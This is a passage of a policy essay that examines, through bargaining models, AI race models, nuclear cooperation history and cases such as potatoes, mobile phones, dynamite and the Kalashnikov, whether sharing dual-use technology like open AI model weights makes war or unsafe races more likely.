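Making the two countries equally strong shifts the range of territorial divisions that both prefer to war, but does not widen it. If B obtains A's technology and each side has an even chance of winning, the range for A's share moves to between 0.4 and 0.6. If A already holds 0.65 of the territory, B has 0.35 but could expect 0.4 from a war, so it will fight unless A gives something up. A government that shares military technology with a rival should therefore expect the rival to ask for more.

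The range of possible settlements widens as the cost of war rises. If trade between A and B raises that cost to 0.2 each, they can accept any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8. This supports the argument that shared technology keeps the peace by making countries depend on one another. A technology that lowered the cost of war, for instance by replacing soldiers with machines, would narrow the range.

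Since an acceptable split nearly always exists, Fearon asked why rational governments would fail to agree on one. He found two convincing reasons, which are that governments may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. He accepted that some leaders are irrational and that others start wars because other people will suffer the losses.

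### Sharing information

Suppose countries A and B are each certain of winning a war against the other. Each expects to end up with 90% of the value of what they are fighting over, after the costs of war, and no split can give them both that much. If they shared what they knew about their armies, they would agree on each side's chance of winning and could find a split that both preferred to war. This is close to Bohr's reason for wanting an open world.

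A government can often get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and it may want to hide its strength if it is planning a surprise attack. Its statements alone therefore convey very little. If a government demanded less whenever its rival claimed to be willing to fight, the rival would always claim it, and the government would learn to ignore the claim. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

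Russia and Japan had a similar problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win a war, so they refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about this, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

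Openness helps most when the other side can check what it is told. Inspectors can check a factory, and a rival's engineers can check a published AI model by running it, though the engineers learn only about that model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a study of racing between AI companies, assumes that outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, because companies often keep their newest systems private at first.

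Better information doesn't always lead to peace, either. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British government was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, it became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give, which made war more likely. Powell also mentions Fearon's work on long civil wars. Both sides in these wars usually understand each other's strength after a few years and fight on anyway, so ignorance can't be what keeps them from settling.

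### When the balance of power shifts

A bargain can fail even if both sides know everything, because one of them may later be strong enough to break it. Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. B has a 0.9 chance of winning a war this year, but only a 0.1 chance next year. Whoever wins a war this year takes both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 once if there is a war.

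If B attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If it waits, A can give it all of this year's prize, worth 1. But next year A could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so A will insist on at least that much, leaving B at most 0.2. The best peace that A can credibly offer is therefore worth 1.2 to B, so B attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 1.8 over the two years, but once A was stronger, it would have had no reason to honor the deal.

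B's decision depends on how far its chance of winning will fall:

| B's chance of winning next year | Most that B can get from peace | What B expects from war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | B attacks |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | B attacks |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Peace is possible |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Peace is possible |

Powell shows that this happens whenever the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the first row, the amount A can secure by force rises from 0.1 to 0.8, while peace saves only 0.2.

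Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army before the First World War for roughly this reason. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading anyone. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk fighting.

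Sharing a technology can cause such a shift or prevent one. If a third country gives A the weapon that will make it dominant, B has a reason to attack before A can use it. But if A developed the weapon itself, it can reassure B by sharing it. Suppose that sharing would keep B's chance of winning next year at 0.7. B could then do better by waiting, and A would get at least 0.2 from the peace, compared with the 0.1 it could expect from the war B would otherwise start. European states once did something similar with territory. When one of them gained land, the others expected to gain some too, and Fearon suggests that this reduced their reasons to attack.

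The same model explains why governments may still refuse to hand over a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused because they feared he would use the advantage to press for more, and the result was a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

The speed of a shift matters because A can compensate B only until A becomes the stronger side. If that takes ten years, B can collect ten years of concessions first. But these concessions may not satisfy leaders who care a great deal about the distant future. Russian growth alarmed Germany even though that growth would have taken years.

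A technology can be dangerous even if both sides receive it on the same day, because it may reward whoever attacks first. In the territory example, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A would attack if it had less than 0.7 of the territory, and B would attack if A had more than 0.5, so no split would keep both sides from attacking. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are seldom large enough to cause a war on their own, though smaller ones can make other disputes harder to settle. Tools for breaking into computers may reward attacking first, since an intruder does best before the victim has repaired the flaw.

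### Races to develop a risky technology

Countries and companies can also cause a disaster without fighting, if each neglects safety to be first with a new technology. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with some level of capability and decides how careful to be. A careful team is slower but less likely to cause a disaster, which would be equally bad for everyone. The teams also have a level of enmity. At 0, a team is as happy to see a rival win safely as to win itself, and at 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

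A version with two teams shows how the parts fit together. Let safety run from 0, which means certain disaster, to 1, which means no risk, and let a team's progress be its capability minus its safety. The team behind can overtake the leader only by being even less careful. It will do so if winning that way is better for it than losing to a more careful leader. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. If both teams know the size of the lead, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then:

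| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The table's percentages can't be applied to real companies, but the table does show why sharing capability can raise the risk. A leading developer that gives useful code to a close rival reduces its own advantage, and then has to be less careful to stay ahead. Rivals that don't mind losing to each other can share much more without this problem. Sharing the rewards may therefore be safer than sharing the technology, because it would make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits.

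Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also increased when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it must give up to win, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether neglecting safety would help it win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models governments choosing between a race and a complete pause, similarly suggests that certainty about the technology might encourage a confident frontrunner to race.

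*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to introduce a powerful but dangerous military technology. When states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. Races are usually more dangerous if a small lead makes victory much more likely. The same disclosure could therefore make war less likely by correcting a government's false confidence and make a careless race more likely by showing that the race is close.

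The evidence is also mixed on whether helping the side that is behind makes it more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a multi-round game in which unsafe choices speed up a player's progress but increase that player's own risk. Players behaved less safely when they fell behind, so help might make them more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a country that is behind in a moderately hostile rivalry avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so help could give it a reason to take the risk. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than governments, and the formal model assumes that governments calculate well, so neither result should count for much on its own.

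Some sharing could come with conditions. *The IAEA Solution*, from the same centre, analyses an agreement in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The agreement doesn't need an outside authority to enforce it, because a country that cheats loses what the other provides. When the rewards for being first are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two countries falls within certain ranges. The leader must also have something the other country can't get elsewhere, so a developer who has already published everything has nothing to offer in return.

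Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 model, later wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety methods and goals would plausibly be good in both the short and long run. He was less sure about sharing source code, scientific results, and perhaps information about capabilities, because this might make the race so close that nobody could win while using a safety method that caused any delay. His view fits the two-team model well, since a better safety method lets both teams reduce the risk without giving either a reason to hurry.

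### Potatoes and battles

Researchers can also study how violence changed after a technology spread widely. This is hard for most technologies, because places that adopt a new tool early usually differ from others in many ways. The potato is one of the better cases. After it arrived from the Americas, farmers could grow much more food on land that suited it, and its usefulness depended partly on soil and climate, which governments did not choose.

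In *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900*, Iyigun, Nunn and Qian (2017) compiled the dates and locations of battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa over those five centuries. They used the potato's arrival to estimate how a lasting increase in food production affected fighting, essentially by comparing the change in conflict in places that suited potatoes with the change in places that did not.

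In an earlier version of their study, Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues found that potatoes reduced conflict for about two centuries. In the revised version (2019), they call the reduction "sizeable and permanent". The decline in the earlier version came from civil conflicts, so the study is much better evidence that abundance reduces reasons to rebel than that it stops governments from attacking each other. Fearon's model suggests one explanation, which is that people with enough to eat have more to lose from a fight.

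The result doesn't depend on the places having been similar to begin with, but it does assume that nothing else made the places suited to potatoes more peaceful at the same time. Europe changed so much between 1400 and 1900 that it is hard to be sure of this. Potatoes are also a very favourable case for sharing, because they can feed an army but don't help it attack by surprise.

### Mobile phones and insurgents

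Mobile phones are a harder test because people can use them to organise violence as well as to earn a living. In Africa, they seem to have made violence more common. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) compared maps of phone coverage with the locations of organised violent events. Their published data cover 2007 to 2009. They found that coverage "significantly and substantially" increased the probability of violent conflict. They think phones help armed groups win cooperation and coordinate their members.

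Phone companies may build in places that were already more violent, for instance because more people live there. Pierskalla and Hollenbach tried to rule this out by controlling for lasting differences between countries and between small areas on a grid. They also used a statistical technique based only on differences in phone coverage that have some outside cause. The effect remained, but three years is a short time. Journalists may also hear about more attacks in places where witnesses have phones, which would make phone coverage look more harmful than it was.

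*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) found the opposite in Iraq. It compared the growth of the country's phone network between 2004 and 2009 with records of insurgent attacks. Violence fell when coverage expanded, and according to Washington Monthly's summary of an earlier version of the paper, the average fall near new phone towers was significant. Insurgents could use phones to set off bombs and coordinate attacks, but residents could use them to report insurgents, and the authorities could listen in. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* recounts how intercepted calls helped American forces find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq.

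Both results could be right, because American forces in Iraq were unusually good at intercepting calls and many African governments had no such ability. In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel argue that phones help rebels organise but also help governments and their supporters act against them, so the overall effect depends on which of these effects is stronger. Insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while insurgents in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain them. If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, the Iraqi insurgents were defending a network that on balance helped their enemies, perhaps because they found their own phones too useful to give up.

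Bailard (2015) studied ethnic groups instead of squares on a map to test two explanations for how phones affect conflict, and found only mixed support for them. Researchers therefore know more about whether violence rose or fell in particular places than about why, which makes the results difficult to apply to a new technology. All of these studies are also about violence within countries, and none measures whether two states became less likely to fight after they obtained the same technology.

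### Applying the findings to open weights

Publishing a model's weights shares information and capability at the same time. Rival governments can test the model and correct some of their mistaken beliefs, but their armies and intelligence agencies can also use it. Developers can often share information without the capability by publishing test results, explaining their safety methods or admitting inspectors. If the main aim is to prevent war, theoretical models support these forms of openness more than releasing the weights, though news that a race is close could still make the competitors less careful.

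Everyone can download an open model on the day it is released, but for most military purposes the shift in power would probably be gradual. An army has to buy hardware, adapt the model, connect it to its equipment and train people to rely on it, which gives other governments time to respond. Hacking needs much less preparation, so if a release suddenly gave one state a way into a rival's military networks, the rival might have only weeks to decide what to do.

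The effect also depends on who can use the model. A release may narrow the gap between two countries that both have large data centres, and widen the gap between one of them and a neighbour that has the same model but no data centres. Even between two countries with large data centres, a smaller gap could calm the one that was falling behind or encourage it to demand more. A government that already fears being overtaken is reassured by a model that helps it keep up, but it may see a reason to attack early if its fast-growing rival has the same model.

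## What nuclear cooperation shows

Governments have already tried to share a technology that can produce either electricity or weapons. Since the 1950s, they have given nuclear reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to build bombs. Political scientists have recorded which countries received this help and which later sought weapons.

The sharing was risky because civil and military programmes can use the same equipment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few per cent for a power station, or to about 90% for a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that bomb-grade uranium has thirty times as much uranium-235 as reactor fuel but isn't thirty times as hard to make. Reactors also turn some of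 their uranium into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and the plant's owner can then use it in new fuel or a bomb.

### The plans of 1946

In the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, advisers to the American secretary of state found that bombs and civil uses of nuclear energy depended on "the same industry and same technology" (quoted in Miller, 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*).

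The advisers doubted that inspecting each country's plants would be enough, because an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to work out what the government meant to do with it. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving the safer uses to individual countries. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever the government intended. The authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would not get far ahead of the others.

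President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up, and it refused to give up its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

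The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk, a clear example of the commitment problem. A more generous American offer might also have failed, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

By the end of 1953 Britain also had the bomb, and little remained of the American nuclear monopoly. That December, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that he feared a future in which nuclear-armed nations were "doomed malevolently to eye each other indefinitely across a trembling world" (Nephew and Bowen, 2025, *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*). He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. This plan became known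 as Atoms for Peace.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but governments never gave it much nuclear material and mostly made deals directly with each other. The Americans hoped these deals would bring them influence as well as goodwill. According to Miller, the National Security Council expected in a 1957 report that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and records of where the material goes.

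India's 1974 nuclear test exposed the weakness of these early deals. Canada had supplied a research reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed. India had built its own reprocessing plant with chemical equipment from America and Europe, and Americans had trained some of the plant's staff. Fuhrmann's dissertation explains that India's interest in weapons was not yet a major worry for the sellers.

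The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, had meanwhile formalised the exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their civil programmes. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested weapons could keep them for the time being, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

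The right to peaceful technology can cover enrichment and reprocessing, so a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can legally build much of what it would need for a bomb and then leave. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Suppliers have tried to close this gap by adding conditions. Gibbons writes in *Supply to Deny* that after India's test, most large suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and she argues that the offer of technology persuaded countries to join. From 1978 the United States also required inspections of all a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* how the United Arab Emirates, in a 2009 deal with the United States, and later Taiwan promised not to make nuclear fuel at all.

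When Fuhrmann wrote his dissertation, no country had acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the treaty. This is a good record, but it overstates how well the treaty works, because governments set on a bomb can stay out or leave. Members can also cheat. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, which was fought mostly for reasons other than its nuclear program.

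### Whether civil help spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that Atoms for Peace had partly defeated its own purpose. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. He concluded that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

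He suggests that the help gives a country skills and equipment, and also tempts leaders who had not planned to build a bomb, because much of the work has already been done. South Africa, for example, began a peaceful nuclear explosives programme with American help in the 1960s and turned it into a weapons programme in the 1970s. South Africa's growing isolation and its fear of Cuban troops in Angola also contributed.

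The dissertation, an earlier version of this work, estimates that each extra agreement raised the rate at which countries started weapons programmes by 11% and the rate at which they acquired weapons by 12%. Argentina went from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978, when it began its military programme, so its estimated risk roughly doubled. Having a long-standing rival raised the rate far more, by 868%.

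The evidence for the 11% is not very strong. With one list of programme dates, the result passes the usual statistical test, which allows a 5% chance of a false positive, but with another it passes only a looser test that allows 10%. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium were among the countries that received the most agreements, and none pursued a bomb. All four were American allies, and Fuhrmann's estimates account for alliances, but these cases still show that help alone rarely leads to a weapon.

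Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked at a much narrower kind of help. He counted assistance as sensitive only if a country received help designing or building a bomb, a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so reactors did not count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000, including Israel, Pakistan, Japan and Libya. Sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by more than 700% in data on 156 countries. The increase was 338% among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes.

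The histories of Israel and Iraq make the figure easier to believe. In 1958 Israel had little more than a small research reactor. France built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a bomb design, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled a weapon. Iraq had less foreign help. It spent many billions of dollars trying several methods of uranium enrichment and did not get a bomb.

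Still, of the nine countries that acquired weapons in Kroenig's data, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Removing each of them in turn did not change his result, but three is a small number of cases. Suppliers also tended to help countries that shared an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb. When Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries that got no help, the effect became larger. He could match them on wealth, rivalries and alliances, but not on how badly their leaders wanted the weapon.

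### The case that power stations are fairly safe

Miller thinks Fuhrmann's agreements cover too much. More than twenty countries signed agreements about nuclear power and never started to build a power reactor. He therefore counted only countries that had one in operation or under construction, and compared how often countries with and without one began to pursue weapons between 1954 and 2000. The last column follows from his percentages:

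| Countries | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | about 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | about 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | about 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | about 4 |

The apparent link between nuclear power and weapons programmes in the bottom half of the table depends on four cases. One is Iran, which began its weapons programme while work on its reactor was stopped because of a war. Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, so they would find a bomb easier to build anyway. When Miller allowed for this, countries with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of pursuing weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Countries with an industrial economy had about seven times the odds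 of those without one.

He also looked at 17 countries that had pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. Four of the nine with energy programmes acquired weapons, as did three of the eight without. This result is fragile too. If North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, is counted in the first group, the success rates become 50% and 28.5%.

Miller admits that an effect is hard to detect with so few cases. His study is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. It also leaves out research reactors, such as the one India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. Miller and Fuhrmann disagree about power stations, but Miller's results are compatible with Kroenig's. A government can sell a power reactor but refuse to sell a reprocessing plant, and the evidence suggests that the refusal matters more than the sale.

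Miller gives two reasons why energy programmes might discourage weapons. The first is that they attract attention. Foreign firms visit, inspectors check the fuel, and intelligence agencies know which sites to watch. Israel and North Korea instead hid their most important plants. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq's chances of building a weapon depended critically on getting a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq then pursued enrichment in secret. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, similarly credits scientific cooperation with giving the United States a view into China's nuclear complex, though in an article advocating more of it.

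Miller's second reason is that countries with nuclear power stations have more to lose. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government caught building a bomb could lose its fuel supply and then its electricity. Suppliers have this influence only while customers need them. A Belfer Center (2017) brief based on Miller's article warns that the United States loses some of that influence as its nuclear industry shrinks.

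These restraints exist because people feared that reactors would spread nuclear weapons, a fear Miller calls a partly self-defeating prophecy. His findings therefore support sharing reactors with inspections and a credible threat to cut off supplies. They provide very little evidence about what would have happened if governments had supplied reactors without conditions.

The studies also end too early to settle the question. Japan received French help with reprocessing in 1971 and has never pursued a bomb, but it could still use that knowledge to build one. Dalton (2026) writes that many of the countries most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are under American protection, and that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea have at least some public debate about acquiring them. These countries seem to be worried about their security. Reactor sales did not cause those worries, but a country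 with an advanced civil nuclear industry can act on them much sooner.

### Whether the weapons themselves prevented war

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz rejected an assumption shared by everyone in the dispute about reactors, that fewer nuclear weapons states would be better. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start wars when they think they can win without losing too much, and that no leader can expect that of a nuclear war. He thought even a small arsenal deters attack, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying every bomb. He therefore expected a slow spread of the weapons to make wars rarer. In the terms of Fearon's bargaining model, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that almost any settlement is better than fighting.

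Scott Sagan answered Kenneth Waltz in a book they wrote together in 1995. Sagan accepted that a sensible leader wouldn't start a nuclear war, but argued that the armed forces who look after the weapons have their own habits and interests. Officers may favour attacking a rival before its arsenal is ready. They may also keep weapons in ways that invite accidents and then hide the mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an American base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm rang at another base, and pilots ran to aircraft with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan expected new nuclear states to do worse because they may have less money for safety and less stable governments.

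In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus tested the idea statistically by comparing pairs of countries year by year. Two countries with nuclear weapons were far less likely to go to war with each other, but they took more risks in smaller disputes. War was more likely when only one of the two had nuclear weapons. These findings would be a good argument for letting a rival catch up if they were reliable.

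Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, who also wrote the study of reactors, replied in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that the earlier work implied that two nuclear powers were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. Such a large number suggests a problem with the method, since there are hardly any wars between nuclear powers to base an estimate on. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found no significant reduction in war between nuclear powers. Pairs of countries with only one nuclear power had more low-level conflict but not more wars.

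The historical record can't settle whether nuclear weapons prevent wars, because nobody knows how often hostile nuclear powers would have fought without them. As a rough calculation, suppose ten hostile pairs of nuclear powers have each existed for forty years, or 400 "pair-years" in total, and have fought one war, between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. If such pairs would have fought about once in 200 pair-years without the weapons, the chance of seeing one war or none is 41%, so one war would be unsurprising. If they would have fought once in 50, the chance is about 0.3%, so the weapons probably did prevent wars. As the historian Francis Gavin wrote in H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Forum 21* (2019), it is close to impossible to make definite statements about an event that never happened.

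Waltz may well be right about the United States and the Soviet Union, but the weapons would have to keep preventing war for as long as anyone has them, and one failure could do more harm than all the wars they prevented. The period before a country gets the bomb is also dangerous. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme when they think its owner might use the weapons or behave aggressively. Many of the programmes in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection when they were attacked. Inspection did not reassure the attackers enough in those cases, or in June 2025, when Israel and the United States used force against Iran's programme.

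### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Superintelligence Strategy* and *The IAEA Solution* both borrow from nuclear policy, with good reason. Much like an enrichment plant, a capable AI model has both civilian and military uses, and an inspector who looked only at the equipment would struggle to tell which the owner intended. Rival governments would also face the same problem as in 1946, since neither would want to accept limits until it trusted the other to keep them.

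Trading access for restraint could work for AI too, as long as customers keep needing the supplier. A government that relies on a hosted model is like a country that imports its reactor fuel. The supplier can ask for inspections and cut off the service if the customer breaks its promises. Specialised chips might give suppliers similar influence. Once a country has downloaded open weights, the supplier loses this influence, though it can still withhold the next version.

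Developers might also copy the distinction between reactors and reprocessing plants. They could filter dangerous biology out of the training data before publishing a model, which would be like trying to supply a power station without the means to make a bomb. This is harder with hacking, because a model that learns to program well will generally also learn a lot about how programs fail.

The comparison is weakest on scarcity, which is what makes nuclear controls possible. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* names separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium as the two dual-use nuclear materials that matter most for proliferation. Inspectors can weigh both, and any missing material is a reason to worry. When someone copies a model's weights, nothing goes missing, and one copy can become a million in a week. Toner's imaginary world, in which a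 bomb needs less uranium every year, is closer to AI than the real nuclear case is.

Even generous nuclear help took years to produce a weapon. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958, China helped Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. At every step, recipients had to build plants and learn to run them. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant worked. When a model's weights are open, anyone with the hardware can use it within hours and pass it on the same day, though they may still need skill to do serious harm with it.

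Finally, only a handful of governments had to be persuaded not to build a bomb. Each has a territory, a population and an electricity supply, so others can inspect it, sanction it or threaten to retaliate. Both Waltz's argument and the treaty depend on this. A criminal group with a downloaded model may have no known location, and it would lose nothing if its country's reactors ran out of fuel. Nuclear history is therefore more useful for making agreements between governments about their most powerful AI systems than for deciding whether to publish a model that anyone can run.

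## What explosives, rifles, encryption and pathogen research show

Dynamite, assault rifles, encryption software and research on dangerous viruses resemble open AI models more than nuclear weapons do, because individuals and small groups can obtain them. Governments, companies or scientists tried to restrict each of them, and the results varied widely.

### Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment

In her book *Power to the People* (2020), the American political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin tried to explain why violent groups adopt some technologies and ignore others. She distinguishes between closed and open periods of invention. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) gives nuclear weapons, battleships and radar as examples of closed technologies, which were expensive, hard to build and controlled by governments. In an open period, anyone can buy a new technology, alter it and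 find uses its inventor never considered. Cronin thinks the last open period before today's was the late nineteenth century, when Alfred Nobel experimented with explosives in a shed behind his family's home and Guglielmo Marconi built a radio in an attic.

Cronin calls the resulting shift of power from states to small violent groups "lethal empowerment". *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) lists her criteria for the weapons these groups adopt. The weapons are accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It also helps if they work in many settings, combine well with other new technologies, have symbolic appeal and can be used in unexpected ways. Insurgents have rarely used the most advanced technology of their day.

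Cronin argues in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that it once took a national army to mobilise people for violence, project power over a distance and coordinate complex systems. She thinks digital technology now lets small groups do all three.

### Dynamite

Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer alternative to liquid nitroglycerine. Miners and railway builders were the first to benefit. Armies had little use for it because it was too violent and unstable for long-range artillery, so revolutionaries learned to make small dynamite bombs before military experts took much interest in them.

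Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents and his own factories around the world, but competitors were soon selling as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict something that mines and railways relied on, and anyone in Oregon could buy it for 36 cents a pound.

In 1881 Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb, and in 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed at least 30 people. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934. They frightened people enormously, but at about 19 a year they were rare given how much dynamite was in everyday use. According to Hammes, the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that easy access mattered, but the factories supplied mines and industrial towns, where bitter labour disputes were also common, so the distance alone can't show how many bombings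 a shortage of dynamite would have prevented.

Cronin also says that dynamite set off a wave of violence that included dozens of assassinations. Many of the assassins did not need it. Attackers stabbed the French president in 1894 and the Austrian empress in 1898, and shot the king of Italy in 1900 and the American president in 1901. Dynamite did give the assassins' movements a terrifying reputation and a way to attack crowds and buildings.

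Britain adapted fairly early. The *Explosives Act, 1875*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, regulated the manufacture, storage, sale, transport and import of explosives. According to The Conversation, Vivian Majendie, an artillery officer who knew how explosive devices were put together, advised the government on the wording. The law did not stop Irish republicans from bombing British cities in the early 1880s. Under the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*, maliciously causing an explosion likely to endanger life was a crime even if nobody was hurt.

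Hammes credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe. The United States did not regulate dynamite, and he writes that bombings continued there until the country dealt with their social causes. Europe and America differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, and the counts are unreliable. Hammes gives a total of 216 bombings by American anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934. He also cites a newspaper report of one bombing a month in Chicago in 1908, and at that rate Chicago alone would have reached 216 in 18 years. The total must leave out many bombings, perhaps because they had nothing to do with politics.

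### The Kalashnikov rifle

The AK-47 began as a state secret. Stalin thought the rifle gave Soviet soldiers an advantage, so the Soviet Union did not export it even to its North Korean allies during the Korean War. Foreigners saw it clearly during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a rebel holding one.

Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used the rifle to win friends and as a kind of currency, because the rouble was worthless abroad. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*, a scholarly discussion of Cronin's book, recount how China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making it. Yugoslavia took the rifle apart to work out how to make its own. The rifle benefited the Soviet army first, then Soviet allies, and then rebels of every kind, some of whom used it against the governments that had produced it.

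The Kalashnikov suited rebels because it was light, reliable and quick to learn. Cronin cites data showing that rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She thinks the rifle was one of several reasons for the increase. How much it contributed is hard to say, because European empires were collapsing in the same decades and the superpowers were giving rebels money, training and heavier weapons. A rebel victory isn't always a harm, either, since many people regard the end of colonial rule as a benefit, even if it took rifles to achieve it.

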